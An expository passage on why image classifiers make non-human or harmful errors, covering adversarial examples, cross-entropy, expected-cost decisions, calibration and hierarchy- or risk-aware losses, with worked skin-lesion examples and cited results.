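Adversarial examples may be closely related to shortcuts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, then relabeled each picture with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabeled, with dogs labeled as cats. Yet new networks trained on it classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. The faint patterns added by the attack must therefore also occur in real photographs and predict their classes, although people don't notice them.

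Adversarial errors are non-human by design, because the attacker starts with a picture that people recognize and keeps the changes small enough that they still recognize it. Most researchers assume that a small limit $\varepsilon$ on the changes ensures this, and don't check with human viewers. That assumption is usually safe for a clear photograph, but less safe for a photograph of a skin lesion on which dermatologists already disagree, because people might have made the same error before the attack.

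The attacker can also choose which wrong answer the network gives. A clinic that wanted to bill for unnecessary surgery could make the network classify moles as melanomas, and a saboteur could make it miss real melanomas by classifying them as moles. The attack above requires the network's weights, or a similar network on which to develop the attack. Exploiting a known shortcut may require neither, since anyone can stick a colored patch next to a melanoma. People would see the patch but wouldn't expect it to affect the diagnosis.

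### Defending against the worst changes first

The usual defenses are to train the network on attacked pictures or to prove that no change below a certain size can alter its answer. Both tend to reduce accuracy, and both usually treat every change of class as equally bad. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Zhang and Evans proposed concentrating protection on the most harmful changes of class.

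Someone first has to fill in a table of costs, where $C(y,k)$ is the harm done if an attacker turns a picture of class $y$ into a prediction of class $k$. If $A(x_i)$ is the set of answers that the attacker can get for picture $x_i$, including the correct one at no cost, the average harm under the worst attack is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k\in A(x_i)} C(y_i,k)$$

Suppose a missed cancer does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Among 100 lesions, an attacker can make one network miss ten cancers and raise ten false alarms, for an average harm of 1.1 per lesion. The attacker can make a second network miss only two cancers but raise 30 false alarms, for an average of 0.5. The attacker can fool the second network on more lesions, 32 instead of 20, but does less than half the harm.

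The defense depends heavily on the cost table because attacks, unlike accidental errors, are aimed at the weakly protected classes. If the attacker is the clinic that wants to bill for surgery, it will try to cause false alarms, so a cost of 1 for them is too low.

### Whether people can make sense of these errors

People can sometimes guess how a fooled network will label a picture. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's label. The first experiment used abstract patterns that a network had confidently classified as everyday objects. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label about 74% of the time, as they would if they recognized it for nearly half of the pictures and guessed the rest. People also did better than chance in the other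 experiments, which included pictures that look like television static.

Errors of this kind are therefore not always arbitrary. But the participants knew that a machine had given one of the labels, and were trying to guess which. They might have answered "stripes" if asked only what the picture showed. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people would make the error themselves, as the plausibility test requires. Results for abstract patterns also may not apply to altered photographs, in which people can still see the original object. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and ran five more experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks, which depended on the pictures and the alternatives offered. People didn't agree with the networks at all on pictures made by some methods.

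*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the attacks also affect what people see. The researchers altered pictures to fool several networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People who had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, made more errors in favour of the class the attack targeted. This shows that some attacks exploit patterns that human vision also responds to, at least at first glance, but it doesn't show that people would make the same errors with more time to look.

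Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the picture contained no cat. People picked the copy altered toward "cat" more often than chance, including when no pixel had changed by more than two of the 256 brightness levels. The alterations changed the networks' classifications but made people only slightly more likely to choose one copy over the other, and choosing the more catlike of two pictures of a vase does not mean mistaking the vase for a cat.

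## How cross-entropy treats different errors

A network learns a shortcut because the shortcut lowers its training loss, just as a real sign of disease would. For most classifiers, that loss is cross-entropy. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates attribute non-human errors to it because standard losses "treat all misclassifications equally". The formula does treat them equally, but a network's errors may still be spread unevenly over the wrong classes, and developers may be able to deal with harm at other stages besides training.

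### The loss for one image

For a single image, cross-entropy is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

where $y$ is the true class, $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives it, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when the true class gets a probability of 1. It is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it has no upper limit. The training program averages it over many images.

Suppose classifiers A and B, from the confusion matrices at the start, both receive a new photograph of a melanoma. Their probabilities, rounded, are:

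| | Nevus | Benign keratosis | Melanoma (true) | Basal cell carcinoma | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.204 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.204 |

A predicts basal cell carcinoma, which is the wrong diagnosis, but the patient still gets treatment for cancer. B predicts a nevus, so the cancer is missed. Both have a loss of −log 0.3 = 1.204, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability assigned to the correct class, which is 0.3 in both cases.

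### How a training step changes the scores

The softmax function turns each class's score $z_k$ into a probability, so the loss in terms of the scores is

$$L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to the score of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

The last term is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Training moves scores against their derivatives, so it pushes the true class's score up by $1-p_y$ and each wrong class's score down in proportion to its probability. For both classifiers, the upward push on melanoma is 0.7. The downward push in A is 0.6 on basal cell carcinoma and 0.1 on nevus, while in B it is 0.1 on basal cell carcinoma and 0.6 on nevus.

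Training therefore responds differently to the two errors, since it most strongly lowers the score of whichever wrong class was most probable. But the derivative doesn't depend on what the classes mean or how harmful it is to confuse them. Training lowers the score for "nevus" in B exactly as strongly as the score for "basal cell carcinoma" in A, though only B's error would send a cancer patient home. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller et al., 2019) calls this kind of training "agnostic of relationships between classes".

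### Why errors still concentrate on look-alikes

A network can't adjust its scores for one picture alone, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Its last layer usually receives a list of numbers $h$, the picture's features, and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. After a training step of size $s$ on a picture with features $h$, the change in the last layer alters the score of class $k$ for another picture, with features $h'$, by

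$$\Delta z_k = -s\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y])\,(h\cdot h')$$

The product $h\cdot h'$ is large when the two pictures have similar features. A training step that raises the melanoma score for a melanoma therefore also raises that score for similar-looking nevi, and later steps on those nevi lower it again. As a result, the network divides its probability between the two classes on such pictures, and many of its errors are confusions between them. A bright red angioma shares fewer features with a melanoma, so training on one has less effect on the scores for the other.

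On the pet photographs, the Big Transfer network confused cats with dogs in 3% of its errors, while the ResNet-50 that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained with cross-entropy did so in 43%. A classifier that erred equally often on all 37 breeds, and chose its wrong answers evenly among the other 36, would do so in 45%, so the ResNet-50 was hardly better than an even spread. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that errors stay among similar classes.

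Errors that fall mostly between look-alike classes can also be unsafe. *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* describes a network trained on labeled lesions in the ordinary way. When the researchers added rewards and penalties chosen by dermatologists, the network recognized more melanomas. Most of the gain came from melanomas it had previously classified as nevi, the harmless class that most resembled melanoma.

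Bertinetto and colleagues measured the semantic distance between ImageNet classifiers' wrong answers and the correct classes. Over several years of new network designs, the number of errors fell dramatically, but the mix of near and distant errors barely changed. They suspect this is partly because few modern training methods use information about how classes are related. The organizers of the ImageNet competition had once scored semantic distance too, but dropped that score because it ranked the entries in the same order as a count of errors.

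### Why the network learns probabilities

Suppose 100 photographs have exactly the same features, so the network has to give them all the same probabilities, and 60 show nevi, 30 melanomas and 10 basal cell carcinomas. If $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ among them, the derivative averaged over the photographs is $p_k - \pi_k$, which is zero for every class only when $p_k = \pi_k$. The loss is therefore lowest when the probabilities match the shares. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an average loss of 0.90, while putting 0.9 on nevus and 0.05 on each cancer would give 1.26.

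B produced the best answer for these photographs. Its probabilities may be as good as its features allow. If so, the cancer was missed because the program's last step reports only the most probable class.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, a kind of measure that statisticians developed partly to judge weather forecasts. They also describe cross-entropy as an average over many ways of setting the penalties for errors. For each setting, it counts the total penalty from the best decisions that the network's probabilities allow. A network with a low cross-entropy is therefore useful under a wide range of penalties, including ones that its developers never considered.

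### Putting harm into the decision

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and bringing in costs only when making decisions. As in the example of attacks on skin lesion networks, let $C(j,k)$ be the cost of answering $k$ when the true class is $j$. The expected cost of answering $k$ is

$$R(k) = \sum_j p_j\,C(j,k)$$

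and the program gives the answer with the lowest expected cost. If every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer costs nothing, then $R(k) = 1 - p_k$, and the best answer is the most probable class. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, point out that researchers often keep this rule even when they judge a classifier by some other measure, for which it isn't optimal. Reporting the most probable class thus treats all errors alike too, and a developer can change that without retraining anything.

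To decide only between benign and malignant, the program adds up the probabilities of all the cancers to get a total, $q$. Suppose a missed cancer costs 20 and a false alarm 5. (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates use these two numbers as training penalties. They are not measurements of harm.) Reassuring the patient has an expected cost of $20q$, and flagging the lesion has an expected cost of $5(1-q)$. Flagging is cheaper when

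$$q > \frac{5}{5+20} = 0.2$$

B's most probable class is benign, but its total for the two cancers is 0.4. The expected cost is 8 for reassuring the patient and 3 for flagging the lesion, so the program should flag it. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

The same rule can choose among all four classes. If the penalty for confusing two benign or two malignant types is 1, B's expected penalties are 3.1 for melanoma, 3.3 for basal cell carcinoma, 8.0 for nevus and 8.6 for benign keratosis. B would then report melanoma, which is correct.

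The choice of threshold matters in real systems. *MDSkin-Net* (2026) reports that a skin lesion system with the usual threshold of 0.5 caught 52.1% of malignant lesions and cleared 94.8% of the others. Among 1,000 lesions, with 19.5% malignant as in the test set, the system would miss about 93 cancers and raise 42 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it could catch about 70% of the cancers with around 55% of its flags correct, which would mean about 58 missed cancers and 112 false alarms. If each missed cancer has a weight of 20 and each false alarm a weight of 5, the weighted total falls from about 2,070 to 1,720.

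Ferrer and Ramos note that a program can also have the option to abstain instead of choosing a class. If referring a lesion to a doctor carries a penalty of 2 whatever the lesion turns out to be, reassurance has the lowest expected penalty when $q$ is below 0.1, and flagging has the lowest when $q$ is above 0.6. The doctor should see everything in between, including B's melanoma.

Choosing the costs takes care. Elkan criticizes a well-known loan dataset in which refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash in both cases. For skin lesions, patients with cancer bear the cost of a biopsy just as patients without it do, so the table should count only how much worse each error is than the right answer.

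Semantic distance is a poor substitute for these costs. If errors within a superclass cost 2 and errors between superclasses cost 4, as in the earlier tree of lesion types, B's expected cost is 1.6 for nevus and 2.6 for melanoma, so the program still wrongly answers nevus. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) proved that when costs are distances in a category tree, a class with a probability above 0.5 always has the lowest expected cost. Such distances are also the same in both directions, so they can't give a missed cancer a higher cost than a false alarm.

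### When the rule fails

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, at least near the threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that a classifier can be badly calibrated away from the threshold and still support the best decisions. For a threshold of 0.2, it's enough that lesions scored above 0.2 have more than a 20% chance of being malignant, and those scored below it have less.

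The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, doesn't test this. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Karthik and colleagues found errors of 1.6% and 4.3% for networks trained with cross-entropy on two large collections of everyday and wildlife pictures. But these figures concern the probability of the top class, and the decision about a lesion depends on the total probability of all cancers. Ferrer and Ramos also stress that a perfectly calibrated classifier can be useless. In the collection where 19.5% of lesions are malignant, a classifier that always gave a probability of 0.195 would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.2 it would never flag anyone.

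Modern networks are often overconfident. Each training photograph has one label, and a large network can keep lowering its loss by moving the probability of that label toward 1, even for photographs that many doctors would find ambiguous. A common correction is temperature scaling, in which developers divide all the scores by a number $T$ before applying softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which class is most probable. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labeled photographs kept out of training.

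The correction can be too weak when the labels hide disagreement. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose $T$ for a network that classified the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They got 2.03 when they used the majority answer for each picture and 3.18 when they used the full range of human answers. A difference of that size could change a diagnosis. If a network gave a lesion a 5% probability of being malignant in a two-class test, a $T$ of 2.03 would raise this to 19% and a $T$ of 3.18 would raise it to 28%, so only the second would flag the lesion at a threshold of 20%.

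Even good probabilities become wrong when the patients change. Suppose half of the training lesions were malignant, but only 5% are in the clinic that uses the network. If benign and malignant lesions each look the same in both places, Elkan's correction for a new base rate amounts to multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.5/0.5}$$

A probability of 0.4 in the training collection becomes 0.034 in the clinic, so a lesion that the program should have flagged in the collection is well below the threshold in the clinic.

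A new camera or a different tissue stain has no such simple correction. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue with different stains. Methods that improved calibration on the changed pictures often worsened it on familiar ones. Ferrer and Ramos add that such changes seem to harm calibration more than they harm the ability to tell classes apart. A network may still rank most cancers above most moles. If it does, the clinic could use its own labeled lesions to choose a new threshold.

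Confident errors are the hardest to fix. If B had given the two cancers a total of only 0.01, the program would flag the lesion only if it treated a missed cancer as more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, it would also flag every other lesion with more than a 1% chance of being malignant. A well-calibrated network would miss one cancer in every hundred lesions scored at 0.01, which a clinic might accept. But a network that has learned to treat a colored patch as proof of a benign lesion can give that score to any melanoma with a patch beside it. Changing the ratio can't recover information missing from the probabilities, so the network itself has to change.

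### Class weights, focal loss and label smoothing

Three common changes to cross-entropy affect how much each image counts or how confident the network becomes, but none distinguishes A's error from B's. One can test whether a loss distinguishes such errors by swapping the probabilities of two wrong classes and seeing whether the loss changes.

**Class weights** multiply the loss by a number that depends on the true class:

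$$L = -w_y\log p_y$$

A and B both get the weight for melanoma, so their losses remain equal. Developers often weight classes in inverse proportion to their frequency, which has little to do with harm. The test set in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* contained 171 melanomas and 44 dermatofibromas. With training data in the same proportions, the harmless dermatofibroma would get almost four times the weight of melanoma.

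With only two classes, weights can exactly represent how much worse one error is than the other. The weighted loss is lowest when each predicted probability is proportional to $w_k\pi_k$ instead of $\pi_k$. If malignant lesions have four times the weight of benign ones, a lesion with a true 20% chance of being malignant gets a probability of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on the model's output is then equivalent to a threshold of 0.2 on the true probability, so a clinic that also lowered the threshold would adjust for the same difference twice. With more classes, the weights can still favor cancers over benign lesions, but they can't penalize one wrong answer for a melanoma more than another.

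**Focal loss** reduces the influence of images that the network already classifies well:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.001, compared with 0.105 under cross-entropy. The melanoma's loss is 0.49 × 1.204 = 0.59 in both A and B, because the formula again uses only $p_y$.

**Label smoothing** replaces the single correct label with a target that gives every class a little probability. With four classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target for a melanoma is 0.925 for melanoma and 0.025 for each of the others:

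$$L = -0.925\log p_y - 0.025\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k$$

This loss uses the probabilities of the wrong classes, but all the wrong classes have the same target, so swapping the probabilities of nevus and basal cell carcinoma leaves the total unchanged. For training to penalize a missed cancer more than a confusion between two cancers, the loss needs a term that changes with that swap.

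## Training classifiers to make less harmful mistakes

A developer who adds a training term that penalizes some errors more than others has to decide which errors to discourage. Researchers have tried to make wrong answers closer in meaning to the true class, more like the answers people give, or less harmful. A network can improve on one of these goals and get worse on another, so the methods need to be tested on each goal separately.

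### Two losses based on a category tree

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two changes to cross-entropy that favor errors between closely related classes. The hierarchical cross-entropy splits a prediction into a series of choices down a category tree. In the small tree of four lesion types, the probability of melanoma is

$$p(\text{melanoma}) = p(\text{malignant}) \times p(\text{melanoma}\mid\text{malignant})$$

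where $p(\text{malignant})$ is the total for the two cancers. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each choice can then have its own weight:

$$L = -\lambda_1 \log p(\text{malignant}) - \lambda_2 \log p(\text{melanoma}\mid\text{malignant})$$

If both weights are 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy. Bertinetto and colleagues set each weight to $e^{-\alpha h}$, where $h$ is the depth in the tree, so that mistakes near the root cost more than mistakes near the tips. A larger $\alpha$ makes the difference greater. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the loss separates the two classifiers that cross-entropy scored the same:

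| | p(malignant) | p(melanoma given malignant) | Cross-entropy | Hierarchical cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which predicts basal cell carcinoma | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| B, which predicts nevus | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

A training step with the hierarchical loss can also raise the score of a wrong class, whereas cross-entropy lowers them all. For B's melanoma, the hierarchical loss lowers the nevus score by 0.6 but raises the basal cell carcinoma score by 0.025, because that answer would at least be in the right branch of the hierarchy.

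The other method, soft labels, keeps the formula for cross-entropy but changes the target. Instead of a probability of 1 for the true class $C$, the target for class $A$ is

$$y_A = \frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

Here $d$ is the height of the lowest branching point above both classes, divided by the height of the whole tree. For a melanoma, $d$ is 0 for melanoma itself, 0.5 for basal cell carcinoma and 1 for the two benign types. With $\beta = 4$, the targets are 0.85 for melanoma, 0.12 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.02 for each benign type. A low $\beta$ spreads the target widely, and a very high one reproduces the ordinary label.

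Both methods are symmetric, so they treat missed cancers and false alarms alike.

### More mild mistakes, or fewer bad ones?

Bertinetto and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on two image collections, one with 608 ImageNet classes arranged by WordNet and the other with 1,010 species from the nature website iNaturalist, arranged by biological family tree. They measured the distance between two classes as the height of their lowest shared branching point. In the lesion tree, two cancers would be 1 apart, and a nevus and a melanoma would be 2 apart.

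| Collection and loss | Error rate | Average distance per error | Average distance per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet classes, hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet classes, soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| Species, cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Species, hierarchical, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
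| Species, hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Species, soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Species, soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

With the stronger settings, the networks made milder errors on average, but they also made many more of them. Bertinetto and colleagues describe this as a tension between accuracy and distance.

Karthik and colleagues object that most of the apparent improvement comes from those extra errors. Adding mild errors lowers the average distance per error, as the lesion example with 20 added errors showed. Karthik and colleagues plotted how many errors each network made at each distance. Networks trained with the settings that looked best by distance per error made about as many distant errors as those trained with cross-entropy, plus many new near ones.

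The figures in the table fit this explanation. Among 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a network trained with cross-entropy makes 316 errors with an average distance of 6.97. A network trained with the hierarchical loss at α = 0.5 makes 372 errors with an average distance of 6.58. A network could get the second result without improving any prediction if it made the same 316 errors plus 56 or 57 new ones that had an average distance of 4.4.

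Karthik and colleagues recommend averaging the distance over all images, counting correct answers as 0. By that measure, both strong settings are worse than cross-entropy on both collections. The mildest settings slightly reduce the average on the species pictures, from 1.07 to 1.03, with no extra errors. But this advantage disappeared when Karthik and colleagues repeated the training with a different way of preparing the images, which made the networks more accurate. Cross-entropy then averaged 0.96, and soft labels with β = 30 averaged 0.98.

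Tree-based losses can also make the predicted probabilities less reliable. On the ImageNet classes, Karthik and colleagues found a calibration error of 57% for soft labels with β = 4, compared with 1.6% for cross-entropy. Temperature scaling reduced the soft-label error only to 11%. The hierarchical loss had a much smaller error, 6% at α = 0.6. A developer who plans to apply the expected-cost rule afterwards would therefore do better to start from cross-entropy than from strongly softened labels.

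The choice of tree also matters. When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the classes so that the tree no longer reflected visual similarity, the networks did far worse at keeping their errors close to the correct class in the tree. A network can easily learn to confuse one finch with another rather than with a truck, because finches share visible features. A tree that separates benign from malignant lesions is harder to learn, because it puts thin melanomas and the moles they resemble on different branches.

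### Newer methods that use a tree

Some later methods have reduced distance without adding errors. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two networks that identify diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells. One predicts only the species, and the other also learns the larger biological groups. Each got 67 of 219 test images wrong. The ordinary network chose a species from the right genus in 45 of its errors, and the one trained on the larger groups did so in 62. Errors where the chosen species belonged to the wrong taxonomic order fell from 18 to 3. The test set is tiny, but Karthik's objection doesn't apply, since both networks made the same number of errors.

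*H²EDL* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect for aircraft. At almost the same accuracy, the classifier still got the manufacturer right in 38.9% of its errors with cross-entropy and 46.2% with a method that makes decisions level by level.

Other results are harder to interpret because accuracy changed too. In *When Labels Have Structure*, Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) gave the network an output for every branching point in the tree as well as every class. The probability of a branch is the sum of everything below it, and some of the target probability goes to the branching points above the true class. For a melanoma, the target might be 0.6 for melanoma, 0.24 for malignant and 0.16 for the root. This method was more accurate than cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and collection, with an average gain of 4.66 points over all 18. On aircraft, a ResNet-50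 recognized 59 of 70 aircraft families at least as well as it did with cross-entropy. But its accuracy on individual aircraft types also rose from 69.9% to 80.6%, and a network that makes fewer errors gets more families right even if its remaining errors are no closer to the true class.

Chan and colleagues also retested the two losses by Bertinetto and colleagues on photographs of 555 kinds of birds. With α = 0.5, the hierarchical loss raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 59.1% to 69.6%, but another network, ConvNeXt, failed to learn and got less than 1% right. When they trained only a simple final layer on top of a large pretrained network, accuracy was 83.5% with cross-entropy and 64.9% with the hierarchical loss. The drop in accuracy that Bertinetto and colleagues found therefore depends on the network and how it is trained.

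*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) uses a tree without training a network. CLIP turns pictures and written descriptions into lists of numbers and classifies a picture by finding the class whose description matches it best, so changing the descriptions changes the errors. Liang and Davis had a chatbot write the descriptions by asking it two kinds of question. The first was how a class differs from its neighbors in the tree (a cleaver from a letter opener) and from neighboring branches (a cleaver from a power tool). The second was what the class looks like, with a group it belongs to named in the question, as in "a cleaver (a type of knife)". Naming the group also prevented misunderstandings, such as the chatbot taking "hay" for the greeting "hey".

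Across five collections of food, actions, birds, scenes and ImageNet objects, average accuracy rose from 76.2% with CLIP's standard descriptions to 78.5%, but the average distance per error fell only from 2.48 to 2.43. On ImageNet, the number of errors fell by 2.3% and the distance per error by 1.5%, so the remaining errors were barely closer to the correct class than before. When Liang and Davis used only the comparisons between neighboring classes, the distance per error improved on two collections because the model made many more mild errors, the same problem Karthik and colleagues had described.

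### Training on people's answers

A category tree contains no information about what people see in a picture. Peterson and colleagues used such information directly by training networks on CIFAR-10H, their collection of about 51 human answers per picture. If 12 of 50 people take a blurred cat for a dog, the target is 0.76 for cat and 0.24 for dog, and the loss is

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of people who chose class $k$. A clear picture of a cat keeps a target close to 1.

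They trained eight kinds of network this way and compared them with copies trained on ordinary labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less familiar animals and vehicles, such as zebras, which should be classified as horses. The networks' second choice matched people's second choice about 5% more often. The networks were also much less confident when wrong, but only slightly less confident when right. This would help a clinic that refers doubtful cases to a doctor.

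Part of the improvement came from using a separate human label for each picture. For one network, VGG, cross-entropy measured against people's answers was 0.54 after further training on ordinary labels. It fell to 0.42 when every picture in a class had the same averaged human label, which shows, for example, that people sometimes confuse cats with dogs. It fell further, to 0.34, when each picture had its own label, which also shows which cats people confuse.

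Peterson and colleagues didn't test whether the networks' actual errors were ones that people also made. Hou's later experiment suggests that such an effect exists but is small.

Olmo and colleagues used class similarity scores as training targets. Training with scores from their fifty online workers gave 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.9% for ordinary cross-entropy. Scores from WordNet gave 86.0%, and class averages of Peterson's human labels gave 83.6%. For ImageNet, they briefly retrained a large network with WordNet scores, which lowered its accuracy by about one point. People rated the reasonableness of the network's errors at an average of 2.9 on the scale from 0 to 4, up from 1.5 before retraining.

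This is direct evidence that training can make errors more understandable, but it comes from only 50 pictures, chosen from those that both networks had put in a class far from the true one. The effect on ordinary errors may be much smaller. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two networks gave the same wrong answer for 69% of the pictures that both got wrong. The retrained network's answer was closer to the true class in WordNet for 18%, and the original's was closer for 13%. The raters also judged how reasonable each error was, and they may not have made the same errors themselves.

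### Matching people's sense of similarity

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) changed which pictures a network treats as similar, rather than which labels it learns. In their task, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. A network can do the same by comparing its internal features for the three pictures and picking the one least like the others. Networks did reasonably well near the boundaries of familiar categories but poorly on broad distinctions. One standard network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of similarities in texture, color or background.

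People can't judge enough triplets to retrain a large network, so the researchers did it in stages:

1. They adjusted the features of one large network so that its choices matched an existing set of human judgments. This "teacher" agreed with people 61.7% of the time, when the most that the variation between people allowed was 66.7%.
2. The teacher judged new triplets of ImageNet pictures, including how close each decision was.
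3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

On triplets of broadly different things, the original networks agreed with people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After retraining, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more than the 62% agreement among people. The networks' uncertainty also became a much better predictor of how long people took to decide.

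Classification also improved. When the networks learned each class from a single example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong and people tend to get right. This gain on ImageNet-A is the best sign that the method reduces non-human errors, because many of the errors it removed must have been ones that people wouldn't make. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't report whether the remaining errors match people's, and a network that judges triplets as people do may still make different mistakes.

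People's answers are a good training target for images of cats and dogs, which people nearly always label correctly, but a riskier one for skin lesions. In the invented example of 50 dermatologists, 27 mistook a biopsy-confirmed melanoma for a nevus. A network trained on their answers would learn a target of 0.54 for nevus, so training would reward it for missing the cancer and make its errors both more human-like and more harmful.

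### A penalty for missed cancers

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates aim at harm itself with their Risk-Calibrated Loss. It multiplies the cross-entropy for each image by a penalty that depends on the true class $y$ and the network's current prediction $\hat y$:

$$L = M_{y,\hat y}\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

In the proposed setting, $M$ is 1 for a correct answer or an error within a superclass, 5 for a false alarm (α) and 20 for a missed cancer (β). For the melanoma that A and B both misclassify, A's loss stays at 1.20 and B's rises to 24.1. Unlike class weights, focal loss and label smoothing, this loss passes the swap test.

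It does so only by changing how much each image counts. The penalty stays constant as long as the most probable class stays the same, so it simply multiplies the derivative from cross-entropy:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = M_{y,\hat y}\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y])$$

| Push on B's scores | Nevus | Melanoma (true) | Basal cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
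| Risk-Calibrated Loss | −12 | +14 | −2 |

Every push is 20 times stronger, but their proportions are the same, as if the melanoma appeared 20 times in the collection. The push against basal cell carcinoma therefore grows by the same factor as the push against the dangerous answer, even though an answer of basal cell carcinoma would have got the patient treated. The hierarchical cross-entropy, by contrast, raised the score of basal cell carcinoma.

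The penalty also changes abruptly when the prediction does. Suppose a group of photographs have identical features, but 30% show melanomas and 70% show nevi. While the network predicts "nevus", each melanoma counts 20 times and each nevus once, so training raises the predicted probability of melanoma. Once that probability passes 0.5, the network predicts "melanoma". Each nevus then counts five times and each melanoma once, so training lowers the probability again. The same happens for any share of melanomas between about 5% and 83%.

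The formula therefore pulls the network toward a tie for a wide range of ambiguous lesions. With the same two penalties, the expected-cost rule would give a definite answer by flagging any lesion with more than a 20% chance of being malignant. Real photographs differ from each other, so the effect will be less clear-cut in practice. But probabilities trained this way no longer estimate the chance of cancer, and a clinic would have to recalibrate them before using them to make decisions.

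### Results on four kinds of medical image

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the loss on brain scans, skin lesions (ISIC 2018), breast tissue (BreaKHis) and prostate tissue (SICAPv2). They used two networks for each, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16. Their main comparison is with focal loss:

| Images and network | Critical error rate, focal loss | Critical error rate, new loss | Accuracy, focal loss | Accuracy, new loss |
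|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Brain, ViT | 0.20% | 0.10% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Breast, ResNet-50 | 2.95% | 2.36% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Breast, ViT | 0.89% | 0.59% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
| Prostate, ResNet-50 | 9.07% | 6.23% | 63.6% | 69.3% |
| Prostate, ViT | 10.69% | 0.81% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 39.41% | 18.24% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Skin, ViT | 43.32% | 24.10% | 76.3% | 69.0% |

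The critical error rate fell in every case where it could, but accuracy fell in six of the eight cases. The clearest success is the ResNet-50 on prostate tissue, which missed fewer cancers and was more accurate.

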